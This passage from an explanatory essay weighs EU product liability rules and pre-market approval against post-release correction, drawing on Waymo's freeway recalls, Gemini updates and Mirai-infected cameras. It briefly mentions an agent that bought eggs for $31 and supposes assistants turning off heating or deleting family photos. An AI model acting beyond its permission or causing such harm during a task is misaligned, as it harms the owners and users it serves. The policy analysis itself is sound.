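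The company that makes the underlying model may have heavier duties. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties concern the model, but the danger from an assistant also depends on what it is permitted to do, and no official has to check whether it can unlock a door without asking.

European courts may put more pressure on makers than the AI Act does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for a fault that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary security update while it still controls the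 product.

The directive covers injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. If an assistant turned off the heating and the pipes burst, the owner could claim for a ruined floor. If it deleted the only copies of family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help someone like Fowler, whose agent bought eggs for $31.

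Getting evidence is usually the hardest part of such a claim, as the victims in the Benavides case found when they needed Tesla's crash data. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules should help people harmed by neural networks, whose errors even engineers struggle to explain. However, each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and the courts have yet to apply it.

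### Approval first or correction afterwards

Supporters of approval before sale argue that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part in a company's experiment. Those who favour correcting problems after sale reply that requiring proof of safety can keep a safer product off the road, and that nobody counts the people harmed by the delay.

Waymo's early service supports the reply. The company opened in Phoenix in 2020 without having to show a regulator that its cars were safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock thought it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in injuries. If regulators had required that many miles first, the cars would still have been in testing at the end of 2024, after about 50 million driverless miles. Going by the IIHS figures, human drivers would have had about 136 more crashes over those 50 million miles.

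That estimate is too favorable to Waymo, because people would not have driven all those miles. It also relies on hindsight, since nobody could know in 2020 how well the cars would do. Approval could also require less. A regulator that examined a safety case and allowed a small fleet might have delayed the service by months.

The freeway closures of 2026 show the weakness of fixing safety problems after release. Waymo recalled its software in June, decided for itself that the cars were ready and sent them back out. The federal recall system did not require anyone outside the company to check the repair first. In the autumn the cars again drove into closed lanes, and road crews bore the risk of a test they had not agreed to.

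Requiring approval before the original launch might not have prevented this, because a regulator could easily have missed the rare closures that the cars mishandled. A check in June, when everyone knew what to test, would have been more likely to prevent it. California now requires such a check. Its November order puts the burden of proof on Waymo only for freeways, so city service can continue while the company gathers evidence. The DMV still needs staff who can judge that evidence, and it has not explained how many closures, or what kinds, the cars must handle.

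Correction also depends on whether anybody can still reach the product. Waymo took its cars off the freeways within a day, and Google could change Gemini without its users' help, but nobody could withdraw or update most of the cameras that Mirai infected. Rules that apply before sale are therefore more useful for a cheap device that may stay in use after its maker stops supporting it than for a fleet that one company controls. They are less useful for an assistant, because its developer may replace the model several times a year and attackers adapt to each version, so a test passed in January would be poor evidence about the assistant in use in June.
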